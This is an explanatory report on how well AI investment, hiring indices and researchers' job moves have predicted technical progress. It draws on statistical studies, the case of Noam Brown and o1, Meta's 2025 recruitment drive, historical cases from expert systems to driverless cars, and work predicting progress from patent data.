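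The regression covered 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with employment growth about 0.47 percentage points lower. One or two small or volatile countries dominated the estimate, so the effective sample size was only about 2 to 6 countries. A sample that small can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 points. In a second set of countries, with data to 2025, the association disappeared when 2021 was excluded, the year the European labour survey changed its method.

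A correlation can be useful for forecasting whatever its cause, but only if it is stable and the index itself doesn't change. Bertamini and colleagues had two downloads of the OECD.AI index, which showed opposite signs for the same country and year in at least 81 of 208 cases. They found no public notice explaining the revision. Anyone who tests the index as a predictor should therefore keep the version that was available at the time.

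The index's record in Europe also suggests that it lags at least some kinds of progress. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but in the newer download, the median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and then rose to 6.80 in 2024 and 7.96 in 2025. The index covers employers of every kind, most of which adopt AI instead of developing it, so one would expect it to rise after a breakthrough. Part of the rise was a recovery, since the median had been positive before 2021.

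### Venture capital and the hiring index

If investment leads hiring, more venture capital in one year should be followed by more AI hiring in the next. Bertamini and colleagues found some evidence of this. After they compared each country with its own average and removed changes common to all countries in a given year, more AI venture capital was associated with a higher hiring index the following year (coefficient 3.60, standard error 1.73). The p-value was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Without those adjustments, the coefficient was −0.22 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Venture capital in an industry also did not predict employment growth in that industry a year later.

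The adjusted comparison is more sensible because it stops permanent differences between countries such as Britain and Latvia from driving the result. But a p-value of 0.048 from a handful of specifications is weak evidence. The outcome is also a relative index, so it could have risen because total hiring fell. Investors may have put money into AI in countries where other employers were about to cut back on hiring.

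Shares of venture capital can mislead in the same way as shares of job postings. According to Bertamini and colleagues, IT infrastructure took 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, which seems to reflect the judgement of investors across the continent. They recalculated the share for different groups of countries by investor location.

| Investors included | AI venture capital in 2025 | Share in IT infrastructure |
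|---|---|---|
| All European countries in the data | $62.0 billion | 65.2% |
| All except the United Kingdom | $18.7 billion | 37.1% |
| European Union member states | $13.8 billion | 27.8% |

British investors' money for IT infrastructure made up about 54 percent of the European total and more than four-fifths of what the sector received. A few very large deals could have produced that result. OECD.AI's own total for the European Union, $39.5 billion, is about 2.8 times the sum for the member states, and Bertamini and colleagues couldn't reconcile the two. A forecaster would need the number of deals and investors in each country, as well as the amounts, to judge whether European investors in general had turned towards infrastructure.

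## Where leading researchers go and how concentrated they are

A hiring index counts a bank's new data analyst the same as a researcher who can make an untested training method work. Some forecasters therefore track individual researchers, much as Zucker, Darby and Brewer did with star scientists in biotechnology. These forecasters often report a "concentration of talent", a phrase with at least four meanings.

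### Four meanings of concentration

Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 500 researchers, 60 join and 50 leave. Its headcount is now 510 and its net flow is +10. The net flow would be the same if ten people had joined and nobody had left, but the laboratory would not have lost the knowledge of the 50 who left. If five laboratories together employ 3,000 of a field's 5,000 researchers, their combined share is 60 percent. Talent also becomes more concentrated if four of the ten best specialists in robot hands join one team, although this hardly changes headcount, net flow or the five laboratories' share.

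| Measure | Evidence about direction | Evidence about leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Weak, unless split by speciality | Fair, if the researchers have similar skills and computing |
| Net flow | Weak | Some, since it shows who is gaining staff |
| Share held by a few employers | Weak | Suggests the leader will be one of them, but not which |
| Specialists in one problem joining one team | Good | Weak, since rivals can copy a method that works |

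A group of specialists at one laboratory is good evidence of where its work is heading, because they would be an odd choice for any other work. But groups also form by chance. Suppose ten specialists in a problem change jobs in a year, and each is equally likely to join any of 20 laboratories. The chance that a particular laboratory gets at least four of them is about 0.1 percent, and the chance that any of the 20 does is about 2 percent. So a forecaster who watches 50 such specialities should expect to see about one group like this a year, even if no laboratory set out to build one. Researchers also follow their friends, so four moves may reflect one person's judgement.

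### The Gini coefficient

Economists often measure how unequally a total is divided with the Gini coefficient. For $n$ firms, where firm $i$ hires $x_i$ people and the average is $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the differences between all pairs of firms, with each pair counted twice. Suppose four firms hire 1, 1, 2 and 6 people. The six pairs differ by 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. The numerator is therefore 32, the denominator is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, and the Gini coefficient is 0.4. It would be 0 if all four firms had hired the same number, and 0.75 if one firm had hired everybody. With many firms the maximum is close to 1.

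The result depends heavily on which firms one includes. Adding six firms that hired nobody raises the coefficient in this example from 0.4 to 0.76. The coefficient also doesn't show which firms lead, since it would stay at 0.4 if the largest and smallest recruiters changed places.

### AI workers' moves from 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this concentration using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, drawn from Revelio Labs, a company that collects career data. The researchers limited the analysis to 23,596 publicly listed companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia.

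They classified a job as an AI job if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, such as "machine learning", "PyTorch" and "robotics". They then looked for workers whose next job was with a different parent company in the same region, and counted the move as an AI move if the job the worker left was an AI job. The count therefore includes an AI engineer who became a bank's sales manager, but not a programmer who left to take her first AI job.

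| | AI moves, 2010 | AI moves, 2022 | Other moves, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of arrivals | 0.602 | 0.785 | About 0.885 |
| Share of arrivals going to the top tenth of firms | 55.8% | 73.0% | About 83% |

AI workers' moves became much more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other workers' moves. A few very large companies hire a large share of nearly every kind of worker, so by 2022 the market for AI workers was becoming more like the rest of the labour market.

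Part of the rise may come from more complete data. The coefficient covers only firms with at least one arrival, and these firms look alike when most have only one or two. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight firms received AI workers and all eight received the same number, which gives a coefficient of zero. As more moves are recorded, differences between large and small recruiters become visible, and the coefficient can rise even if the large recruiters' true share stays the same. Li and colleagues left out the years before 2010 because the records were sparse, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

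They also estimated how strongly past hiring predicts future hiring. In their model, a firm's chance of attracting the next worker is proportional to $k^{\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of workers it has already attracted since 2010. In the United States, $\alpha$ was 1.046 for AI moves and 0.965 for other moves. A firm with ten times as many past arrivals as a rival would therefore attract about 11 times as many new AI workers, but only about 9 times as many other workers. The estimate doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations: success in hiring may attract more applicants, or some firms may have been more attractive all along.

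### Central firms and their value

To see which firms mattered most, Li and colleagues used PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A firm scores highly if it attracts workers from other firms that score highly:

$$P_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_j P_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of firms, $w_{ji}$ is the number of workers who moved from firm $j$ to firm $i$, $s_j$ is the number who left firm $j$ for any other firm in the network, and $d$ is 0.85. If four of the ten AI workers who left Microsoft went to Amazon, Amazon's score would include 34 percent of Microsoft's.

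Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple had the highest scores among American companies in 2022, but JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten. The consultancies Accenture and Capgemini scored highest in Europe. The network evidently covers companies that use AI at least as much as those that develop it.

Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of firms by PageRank. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of firms in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5 percent of firms in the core for other workers. In Europe, the figures were 66.9 and 91.0 percent. This suggests that concentrated hiring alone is not a reason to expect today's favourite employers to stay on top.

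However, some of the turnover probably reflects how few AI workers move between firms. Firms that ever had an AI job hired an average of 1.65 AI workers a year from other firms in the data, compared with about 156 non-AI workers, so a firm near the edge of the core could drop out because two engineers chose a competitor.

A firm's position in the network was also related to its enterprise value, roughly the value of its shares and debts minus its cash. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a firm's PageRank was associated with a 2.3 percent higher enterprise value the following year. Li and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its AI staff, other staff, assets and cash.

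The result held up in many variations, but in an important one, which also allowed for the firm's earlier value and used a smaller sample, the figure fell from 1.7 to 1.2 percent and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. For 2018 to 2022 alone it was 0.7 percent, well within the margin of error, though the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also studied firms that had suddenly risen in the network. After the rise, these firms were worth about 10 percent more than similar firms that hadn't risen. Their revenue also grew, but the evidence of higher profits was inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that good business prospects could have attracted both workers and investors. A higher valuation also doesn't necessarily mean technical progress, as the swings in Anthropic's share price showed.

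For forecasts of frontier AI, the largest gap in the data is the AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so the data omit researchers' moves from Google to either one. The data also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Because the search terms include "semiconductor" and "logistic regression", a chip factory technician or a bank's statistician could count as an AI worker. The search would also miss a researcher whose profile gives only "member of technical staff".

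Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used the same supplier's records on more than 16,000 American companies to study what firms gain from such hires. They found that firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, but benefited little from hiring from companies without these traits. The study concerns business productivity, not research, but it suggests that forecasters should look at where new staff come from as well as how many there are.

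### Researchers by country

Stanford HAI's AI Index takes its 2025 figures on AI researchers and developers by country from Zeki, a company that identifies these people through their papers, data and models.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 people | Net flow (12-month average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | about 3.5 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58.1 | −2.4 |
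| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | −7.1 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | +0.3 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | −2.6 |

India's per-head figure is calculated from its population of about 1.46 billion. Switzerland has the most researchers per head, but the United States has 22 times as many in total. The total matters more for how much research a country can do, while the per-head figure is a better guide to how specialised it is.

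The data leave out China, so they can't show which country leads. By Stanford HAI's own count, China publishes the most AI papers and produced 41 of the 100 most cited papers of 2024.

Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. This figure may describe arrivals minus departures, since Stanford HAI's mobility data measure net flow. Net flow to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, a full year at the peak rate would have added only about 3,900 people, less than 2 percent of the researchers now in the country. A fall in net flow can therefore take many years to change which country leads.

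According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), Zeki blames the decline on cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by big companies, and other countries' efforts to develop their own AI. The decline began in late 2022, so the science cuts of February 2025 can't have started it.

Zeki also estimated that Google had 35 percent of the top developers of large language models, the largest share, and expected this to give Google a stronger position than OpenAI or Meta in the long term. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, though one year isn't enough to refute Zeki's forecast.

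### Noam Brown's move to OpenAI

Noam Brown is probably the best example of a researcher whose move indicated where AI was going. Brown writes on his website that he helped create the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. At FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, he worked on CICERO, which reached human level at the strategy game Diplomacy.

He had learned from game-playing programs how valuable it is to think before acting. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best human players if it had to move instantly. But its method of searching through possible moves didn't work for poker, and nobody had a method that worked for everything.

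In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), Brown said that language model developers were putting ever more computing into training while the amount used to produce an answer stayed fixed. He called using extra computing to produce answers a big open question and expected "huge, huge gains" from a general solution. He joined OpenAI that July. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models.

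An observer who knew of the interview could reasonably have predicted in July 2023 that OpenAI would make longer thinking a priority. Suppose she had put the chance of this at 40 percent, and thought OpenAI was four times as likely to hire someone like Brown if it was going to make longer thinking a priority as if it was not. Brown's hiring would then raise her odds from 0.67 to 2.67, or a probability of 73 percent. That is a useful change in her estimate of what OpenAI would try, but she would still need other evidence to judge whether it would work.

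An outsider could only have guessed that o1 would arrive in September 2024, because even the people doing the research were unsure. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work, but that the path was never clear and much of the research failed. His colleague Hunter Lightman was less sure until he saw a model notice its own mistake and go back, and score higher in mathematics than any of the team's earlier systems.

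o1 also owed much to researchers other than Brown. Lightman had been working on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI since about 2022, before Brown arrived, and TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* traces the reasoning models back to a team called MathGen. OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, including Brown, and names seven others as leaders of the research. His move was therefore partly a sign of work OpenAI had already begun.

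A count of researchers would probably have missed reasoning models. In March 2025, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that researchers had neglected this direction and that some kinds of reasoning model could have appeared 20 years earlier if people had known the right approach (TechCrunch, *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived*, 2025). That is hard to believe of o1 itself, which depends on a large language model, but his account supports following a few specialists when a field is small.

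Brown's case is also famous because o1 succeeded. Ilge Akkaya, another of the 21, told Sequoia Capital that she had joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robotics was the way to general AI. That work ran into obstacles, so an observer who had applied the same reasoning to her move would have predicted the wrong direction.

Even a correct prediction of where AI was heading would have been a poor guide to which company would lead. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, says that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that reasoning spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months of o1.

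### Meta's recruitment in 2025

Meta tried to join the leading AI companies by recruiting top researchers. Wang and colleagues cite reports that it offered them between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025. By then, according to TechCrunch, the 21 people behind OpenAI's o1 model had become the most sought-after in the industry. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, left OpenAI and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

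These offers are less extraordinary compared with the cost of computing. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research computing, someone who makes that computing 3 percent more productive for a year is worth $300 million. So a huge offer can make sense even if the employer expects a fairly small improvement, and it isn't evidence that the recruit has a breakthrough in mind.

Zhao's move to Meta added little information about the direction of research. It suggested that Meta would work on reasoning models, but McGrew expected every laboratory to concentrate on reasoning in 2025. The move was better evidence about which laboratories were ahead, though it was ambiguous. Meta was acquiring people who had done this work before, but its willingness to pay so much suggested that it was behind.

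At least two researchers who joined the new laboratory that summer returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that hiring top researchers isn't enough to make an organisation capable. The cuts are weak evidence for that, because they spared the small team that included many of the expensive recruits. Meta's AI headcount fell while specialists made up a larger share of the remaining staff, so a forecaster who looked only at headcount would have concluded that Meta was retreating from AI.

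Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about nine months after the main wave of hiring. Even without knowing about the recruits, it would have been easy to predict correctly that Meta would release a major new model within a year, since it had released Llama 4 in April 2025 and would normally have followed it with another model.

The recruitment was meant to improve Meta's position. By Epoch's independent index, OpenAI had the best model both in August 2025, just after the hiring, and in September 2026. The recruits hadn't put Meta in first place by then, although they may have helped it catch up. Checking this would require comparing the gap between Meta's best model and the leader on the same independent tests before and after the hiring. The comparison would also have to allow for computing power, because Meta was also increasing its spending on data centres.

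### Why researchers move

A researcher's move is evidence about research only to the extent that the research motivated it. Other motives produce different evidence, some of it public.

| Reason for moving | What an outsider can infer about AI | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Very little, except that the employer has money | Researchers in unrelated specialities accept similar offers from the same employer |
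| Equity | The researcher expects the company's shares to rise | She leaves soon after her old shares become hers to keep, or accepts a low salary for new ones |
| Compute | Her work needs more computing than she could get | She moves to an employer with more chips per researcher and runs larger experiments |
| Dispute | Something about the old employer | Colleagues leave for several different employers soon after a reorganisation |
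| Safety concerns | Possibly something about unreleased models | She gives specific reasons, gives up money, and leaves frontier research or joins a safety organisation |

When a new employer offers researchers both good pay and work they believe in, it is hard to tell which led them to move. Suppose a company makes equally generous offers to 20 robotics researchers and 20 language researchers, and 12 of the robotics researchers accept but only 5 of the language researchers do. Pay alone wouldn't explain the difference, but the company's robotics plans might. Outsiders rarely learn about declined offers, though, so they usually know only about the 17 people who moved.

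Researchers who stay can be just as informative as those who leave. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, has said that OpenAI doesn't match Meta's offers dollar for dollar and that people happily stay for much less, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. He says they stay because they believe in the company's "upside", which could mean its research, its share price or both. For example, someone who turns down $200 million to keep shares worth $50 million may only be betting that the shares will more than quadruple.

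Moves made to get more compute are more useful to a forecaster, because they connect the researcher's plans with the employer's resources. If several people leave a university or a small company because their experiments have become too expensive, their field has probably reached the point where larger experiments look worthwhile. If they leave a large laboratory with plenty of chips, it more likely gave those chips to other projects. In that case, their departure is evidence that the laboratory has chosen a different direction, even if nobody can yet say whether it chose well.

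A researcher's departure over safety concerns can be evidence about the pace of progress. She may have left because unreleased models were more capable than she expected, or because managers ignored her advice about models that everyone already knew about. A resignation letter that describes a particular capability, or similar accounts from colleagues who don't know each other well, would favour the first explanation, but a general warning is consistent with either.

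Timing helps in judging all of these motives. Five months before he changed employers, when he had no new job to justify, Brown described the problem he wanted to solve. A researcher who first shows interest in a problem on the day her new employer announces her arrival may be repeating the company's plans. That can still be useful evidence of direction, but it isn't an independent judgement that the plans are good.

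## How well money and talent have predicted technical progress

Noam Brown's move to OpenAI came before an important result, but other researchers' moves and other companies' funding rounds led to very little. A forecaster needs to know how often each happens, and can keep count by sorting cases into four outcomes.

| | Result by the forecast date | No result by then |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | Hit | False alarm |
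| Weak signal | Miss | Correct negative |

We can't tell whether a signal predicts success by looking only at successes. Suppose ten of 100 research directions succeed, and eight of those ten had attracted heavy investment. If 72 of the 90 failures had attracted just as much, investors backed 80 percent of both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the investment gave no evidence about which directions would succeed. If investors had backed only nine of the failures, or 10 percent, the ratio would be 8.

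The forecaster also has to decide in advance how much money counts as a strong signal and when the result is due. Otherwise she can turn almost any false alarm into a hit by waiting longer.

| Case | Signal | Forecast at the time | Outcome | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1980s | Sales grew from millions to billions of dollars a year | Software would take over much of the work of specialists | Some useful programs, then a collapse in the market for AI computers | False alarm |
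| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | More than $400 million; about 40 researchers at the start | Computers that reason and converse within ten years | Working computers that few people wanted | False alarm |
| Driverless cars, from 2016 | Billions of dollars; over 2,000 staff at Argo AI alone | Ford: large numbers in commercial service by 2021 | Only small services by 2021 | False alarm about the date |
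| Neural networks, 2004–2012 | Roughly half a million dollars a year for a few small groups | Most researchers preferred other methods | A decisive win in image recognition in 2012 | Miss |
| Large language models, 2019–2023 | $1 billion for OpenAI before GPT-3, much more later | Larger models would keep improving | GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Hit, mainly for the models after GPT-3 |

None of these five cases is a correct negative, meaning an idea that attracted no money and came to nothing, because hardly anyone writes the history of such ideas. The cases therefore can't provide a likelihood ratio. They are more useful for understanding why a signal worked or failed.

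### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

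The Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason by formal logic and eventually converse and translate. Its researchers came on loan from Japan's large electronics companies and national laboratories. The United States then spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme, and Britain planned to spend £350 million on its Alvey programme. Both programmes were partly responses to the Japanese one, so a forecaster could not treat the three governments' decisions as independent judgements.

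In *"Fifth Generation" Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992), Andrew Pollack of the *New York Times* reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, missed many of its goals, and developed technology that its own computer industry didn't want. The researchers had built parallel computers for logic programming, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap. American makers of specialised AI computers had faced the same competition, and their market collapsed in 1987. Some companies kept using expert systems, but the rules were expensive to maintain and the systems couldn't learn from experience.

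At a 1984 conference, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two of the best-known AI researchers, warned that inflated expectations would end in an "AI winter". Investors kept putting money in for about three more years. Anyone who judged the field by its sales in 1985 would have been more optimistic than Minsky and Schank, who knew its methods well.

The Japanese planners chose sensible goals, since today's language models can converse and translate. But these models learn from examples instead of following logical rules written by people, and they arrived about thirty years after the project's deadline. Although the project was good evidence of what people wanted from computers, it was a poor guide to which method would provide it.

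### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a driverless car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in high-volume commercial service by 2021. The following February it promised $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a start-up founded by veterans of Google's and Uber's driverless car projects. Volkswagen later agreed to contribute $2.6 billion in cash and assets. Uber had hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, so forecasters had strong signals from both money and talent.

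In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion.

But the direction was right. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would work within ten years would have been right, although they were still unavailable to most people.

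The investments therefore showed where the technology was heading, but they were a poor guide to how fast it would progress and a misleading one to which companies would lead. Ford and General Motors spent billions and gave up, and the company that leads in the United States had started seven years before the boom. The engineers knew from the beginning that a car can drive well for thousands of miles and still mishandle a rare situation, but they couldn't reliably estimate how much money and time it would take to fix the last of these failures. Larger investments didn't improve that estimate.

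### Neural networks before 2012

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a small programme on neural networks, led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its budget was roughly half a million dollars a year, though published accounts differ. The money paid for meetings and collaboration among a few groups, including those of Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets then available.

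In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest. The network's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it for about a week on two graphics cards sold for video games. Google bought their three-person company a few months later for a reported $44 million. The first large sum came after the decisive result, so a forecaster who waited for large investments would have had no warning of that result.

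A forecaster who followed specialists could have done better, because three of the most committed researchers in the field were meeting regularly to work on one idea. But the Canadian institute was also funding groups in other fields, and universities everywhere had small, committed groups working on neglected ideas. Most of these groups never produced anything comparable. Even following Hinton would later have given a false alarm. In 2017 he and two colleagues published a much-discussed paper on capsule networks, the unusual design that ran badly on standard AI chips. Capsule networks haven't replaced the usual methods.

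### Large language models

Large language models are the best evidence for using investment to predict technical progress, but much of the money came late, as the timing of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI shows.

| Date | Result | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | None |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | None |
| July 2019 | | $1 billion |
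| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | |
| 2019 to 2022 | | Another $2 billion, not announced at the time |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| January 2023 | | A reported $10 billion |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |

Of this $13 billion, Microsoft had promised $1 billion (8 percent) before GPT-3 and announced $10 billion (77 percent) only after ChatGPT. The $10 billion couldn't have paid for GPT-4's training, which had already finished. It was a response to success and could help predict only later models. The remaining $2 billion would have been a useful signal, but outsiders didn't learn of it until press reports in January 2023.

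The first $1 billion came ten months before GPT-3. It was a large sum for a research laboratory but didn't stand out among technology investments of the time. In 2018 SoftBank and Honda had promised Cruise a total of $5 billion. A forecaster who ranked directions by money in 2019 would have put driverless cars well ahead of language models.

She could have told the two apart with evidence about what more money would buy. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as developers increased its size, data and training compute. The curve didn't show which practical skills would appear, but it gave investors a reason to expect a larger model to be better. Driverless car companies had no comparable published curve relating spending to safety. An investment is stronger evidence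 when people have already measured how results respond to spending.

### Talent without money

In these cases money and skilled people mostly arrived together, so it is hard to tell which better predicted progress. The two are easier to separate in the early history of computer weather forecasting.

According to Yang, Sweden owed much of its early lead in computer forecasting to Carl-Gustaf Rossby's return after the Second World War. Rossby had been one of the most eminent meteorologists in the United States, and he brought in former colleagues from America and elsewhere as visitors. Sweden's civilian weather service was sceptical, so he persuaded the air force to pay for daily forecasts. He also had access to a new Swedish computer that was briefly the fastest in the world.

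Japan had skilled researchers in computer weather forecasting but little money to support them. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University published a series of papers on the subject as early as 1950, while many of his students supported themselves by tutoring. The group's largest sponsor was a newspaper, and the group had to use a slow electromechanical computer. Japan's weather service did not get a modern computer until 1959, and almost a dozen of Syono's students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s.

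The gathering of talent was good evidence of where the technology was heading in both countries. But a forecaster who knew only about the researchers would have expected Japan to have a working service years earlier than it did. Although two countries are a small sample, they fit the view that expensive research needs both money and talent, and that whichever is scarcer determines when the research succeeds.

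### Which research topics will grow

Historians choose interesting cases, which may not be representative. A systematic test avoids this problem by making a forecast for every case in a large group and counting how many predictions of progress, and how many of no progress, were right and wrong.

In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) used citations to sort tens of millions of papers from across science into about 100,000 "research communities", groups of papers on the same problem. They then tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally over three years. They counted growth as exceptional if a community's share of all published papers had grown by more than 8 percent a year since its earlier peak.

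They tested ten indicators, and four of them went into the final score:

$$\text{Score} = 0.292\,s + 0.473\,v + 0.100\,r + 0.113\,j$$

Here $s$ is higher the more recently the community's share of papers peaked, $v$ is higher the newer its papers are, $r$ measures whether its authors have begun to cite more recent work than before, and $j$ reflects the number of its papers in 250 leading journals. All four are measured in standard deviations from the average. In 2014 software-defined networking had the highest score in computing, 3.80, of which 2.38 came from the newness of its papers. Its share of papers then grew by 46 percent a year.

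For the 3,261 computing communities with at least 20 papers in 2014, the published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Grew exceptionally by 2017 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to grow | 111 | 148 |
| Not forecast to grow | 61 | 2,941 |

About 43 percent of the forecasts of growth were right, compared with a base rate of 5 percent. The method picked 65 percent of the communities that grew and only 4.8 percent of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Being picked was therefore strong evidence that a community would grow, even though most of the communities picked did not grow as predicted.

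The overall share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of this method. The method was right in 93.6 percent of cases, but predicting that no community would grow exceptionally would have been right in 94.7 percent. Klavans and colleagues therefore used the Critical Success Index, a measure from weather forecasting that divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The computing forecasts scored 35 percent, against a target of 25 percent based on what potential users of an earlier US intelligence research programme had considered the minimum useful accuracy. Six of nine broad fields met that programme's standards.

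The test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers estimated the four weights from forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results aren't a test on entirely new data. With only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, this probably made little difference. Second, and more important for AI, the method missed the 25 percent target in every year when the researchers included communities with fewer than 20 papers. It worked best for established topics and would probably have been least reliable for a small group with a new idea.

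None of the ten indicators measured money, so the study can't show whether funding predicts growth. Three measured a community's size, and they added almost nothing to the prediction once the other indicators were included. An increase in a community's publishing predicted growth much better than the amount it published. Among the larger communities, 18 percent of those at their peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 0.03 percent of those that had peaked more than five years earlier. The researchers also had no data on people entering or leaving a community, which they considered a promising signal for future work.

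More papers don't necessarily mean better technology. The researchers' top ten AI topics for 2018 included generative adversarial networks, a way of producing images that many developers later abandoned for diffusion models. None of the ten labels mentioned transformers, although Google had published the design the year before. Papers about transformers may have been in the group labelled "word embedding", but readers would not have learned from the list that language models were about to overtake most of the field.

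### Patents and the speed of improvement

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, studied technical performance directly. They chose 28 technologies, including batteries, aircraft, solar panels and computer chips, and estimated how fast each had improved from

$$q = q_0\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

where $q$ is performance, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, $q_0$ is its level at the starting time $t_0$, and $k$ is the rate of improvement. Performance doubles every two years if $k$ is about 0.35, and every seven years if it is about 0.1.

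They then collected the US patents on each technology from 1976 to 2013. If effort drives progress, technologies with more patents should have improved faster. The correlation between the number of patents and the rate of improvement was 0.33, with a p-value of 0.085, so the number of patents explained about 11 percent of the differences in improvement rates, and the relationship could be due to chance. The average number of citations per patent within three years predicted improvement much better, with a correlation of 0.76.

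The best equation combined early citations, $C$, with the average year of publication, $Y$. In the corrected version by Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, it is

$$k = -31.197 + 0.0155\,Y + 0.141\,C$$

For a technology whose patents date on average from late 2000, the equation gives a $k$ of about 0.10 if each patent receives two early citations, so performance doubles every seven years. With four early citations, $k$ is about 0.38 and performance doubles in less than two years.

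Benson and Magee were surprised that the number of patents mattered so little. They suggest that every technology depends mainly on inventions made elsewhere, so effort within a field may not determine how quickly it improves. Neural networks, which owed much to chips made for video games, fit this explanation. But a patent count is a crude measure of effort, since an old field may have many patents because of its age. The study also covered only 28 technologies, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

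In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) extended the work to 30 technologies and looked for a more reliable predictor. They chose centrality, which is higher when more chains of citations run through a patent. Technologies improved faster if their patents built on central ones, and this measure accounted for 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates. It also avoids the three-year wait for early citations. That wait matters because patents collect citations much more slowly than scientific papers do, as Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) found in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*.

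An equation that explains 64 percent of the variation can still give a badly wrong estimate for a single technology. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the measured and estimated rates side by side.

| Technology | Measured $k$ | Estimated $k$ | Measured doubling time | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
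| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Computer memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Solar panels | 0.095 | 0.161 | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |

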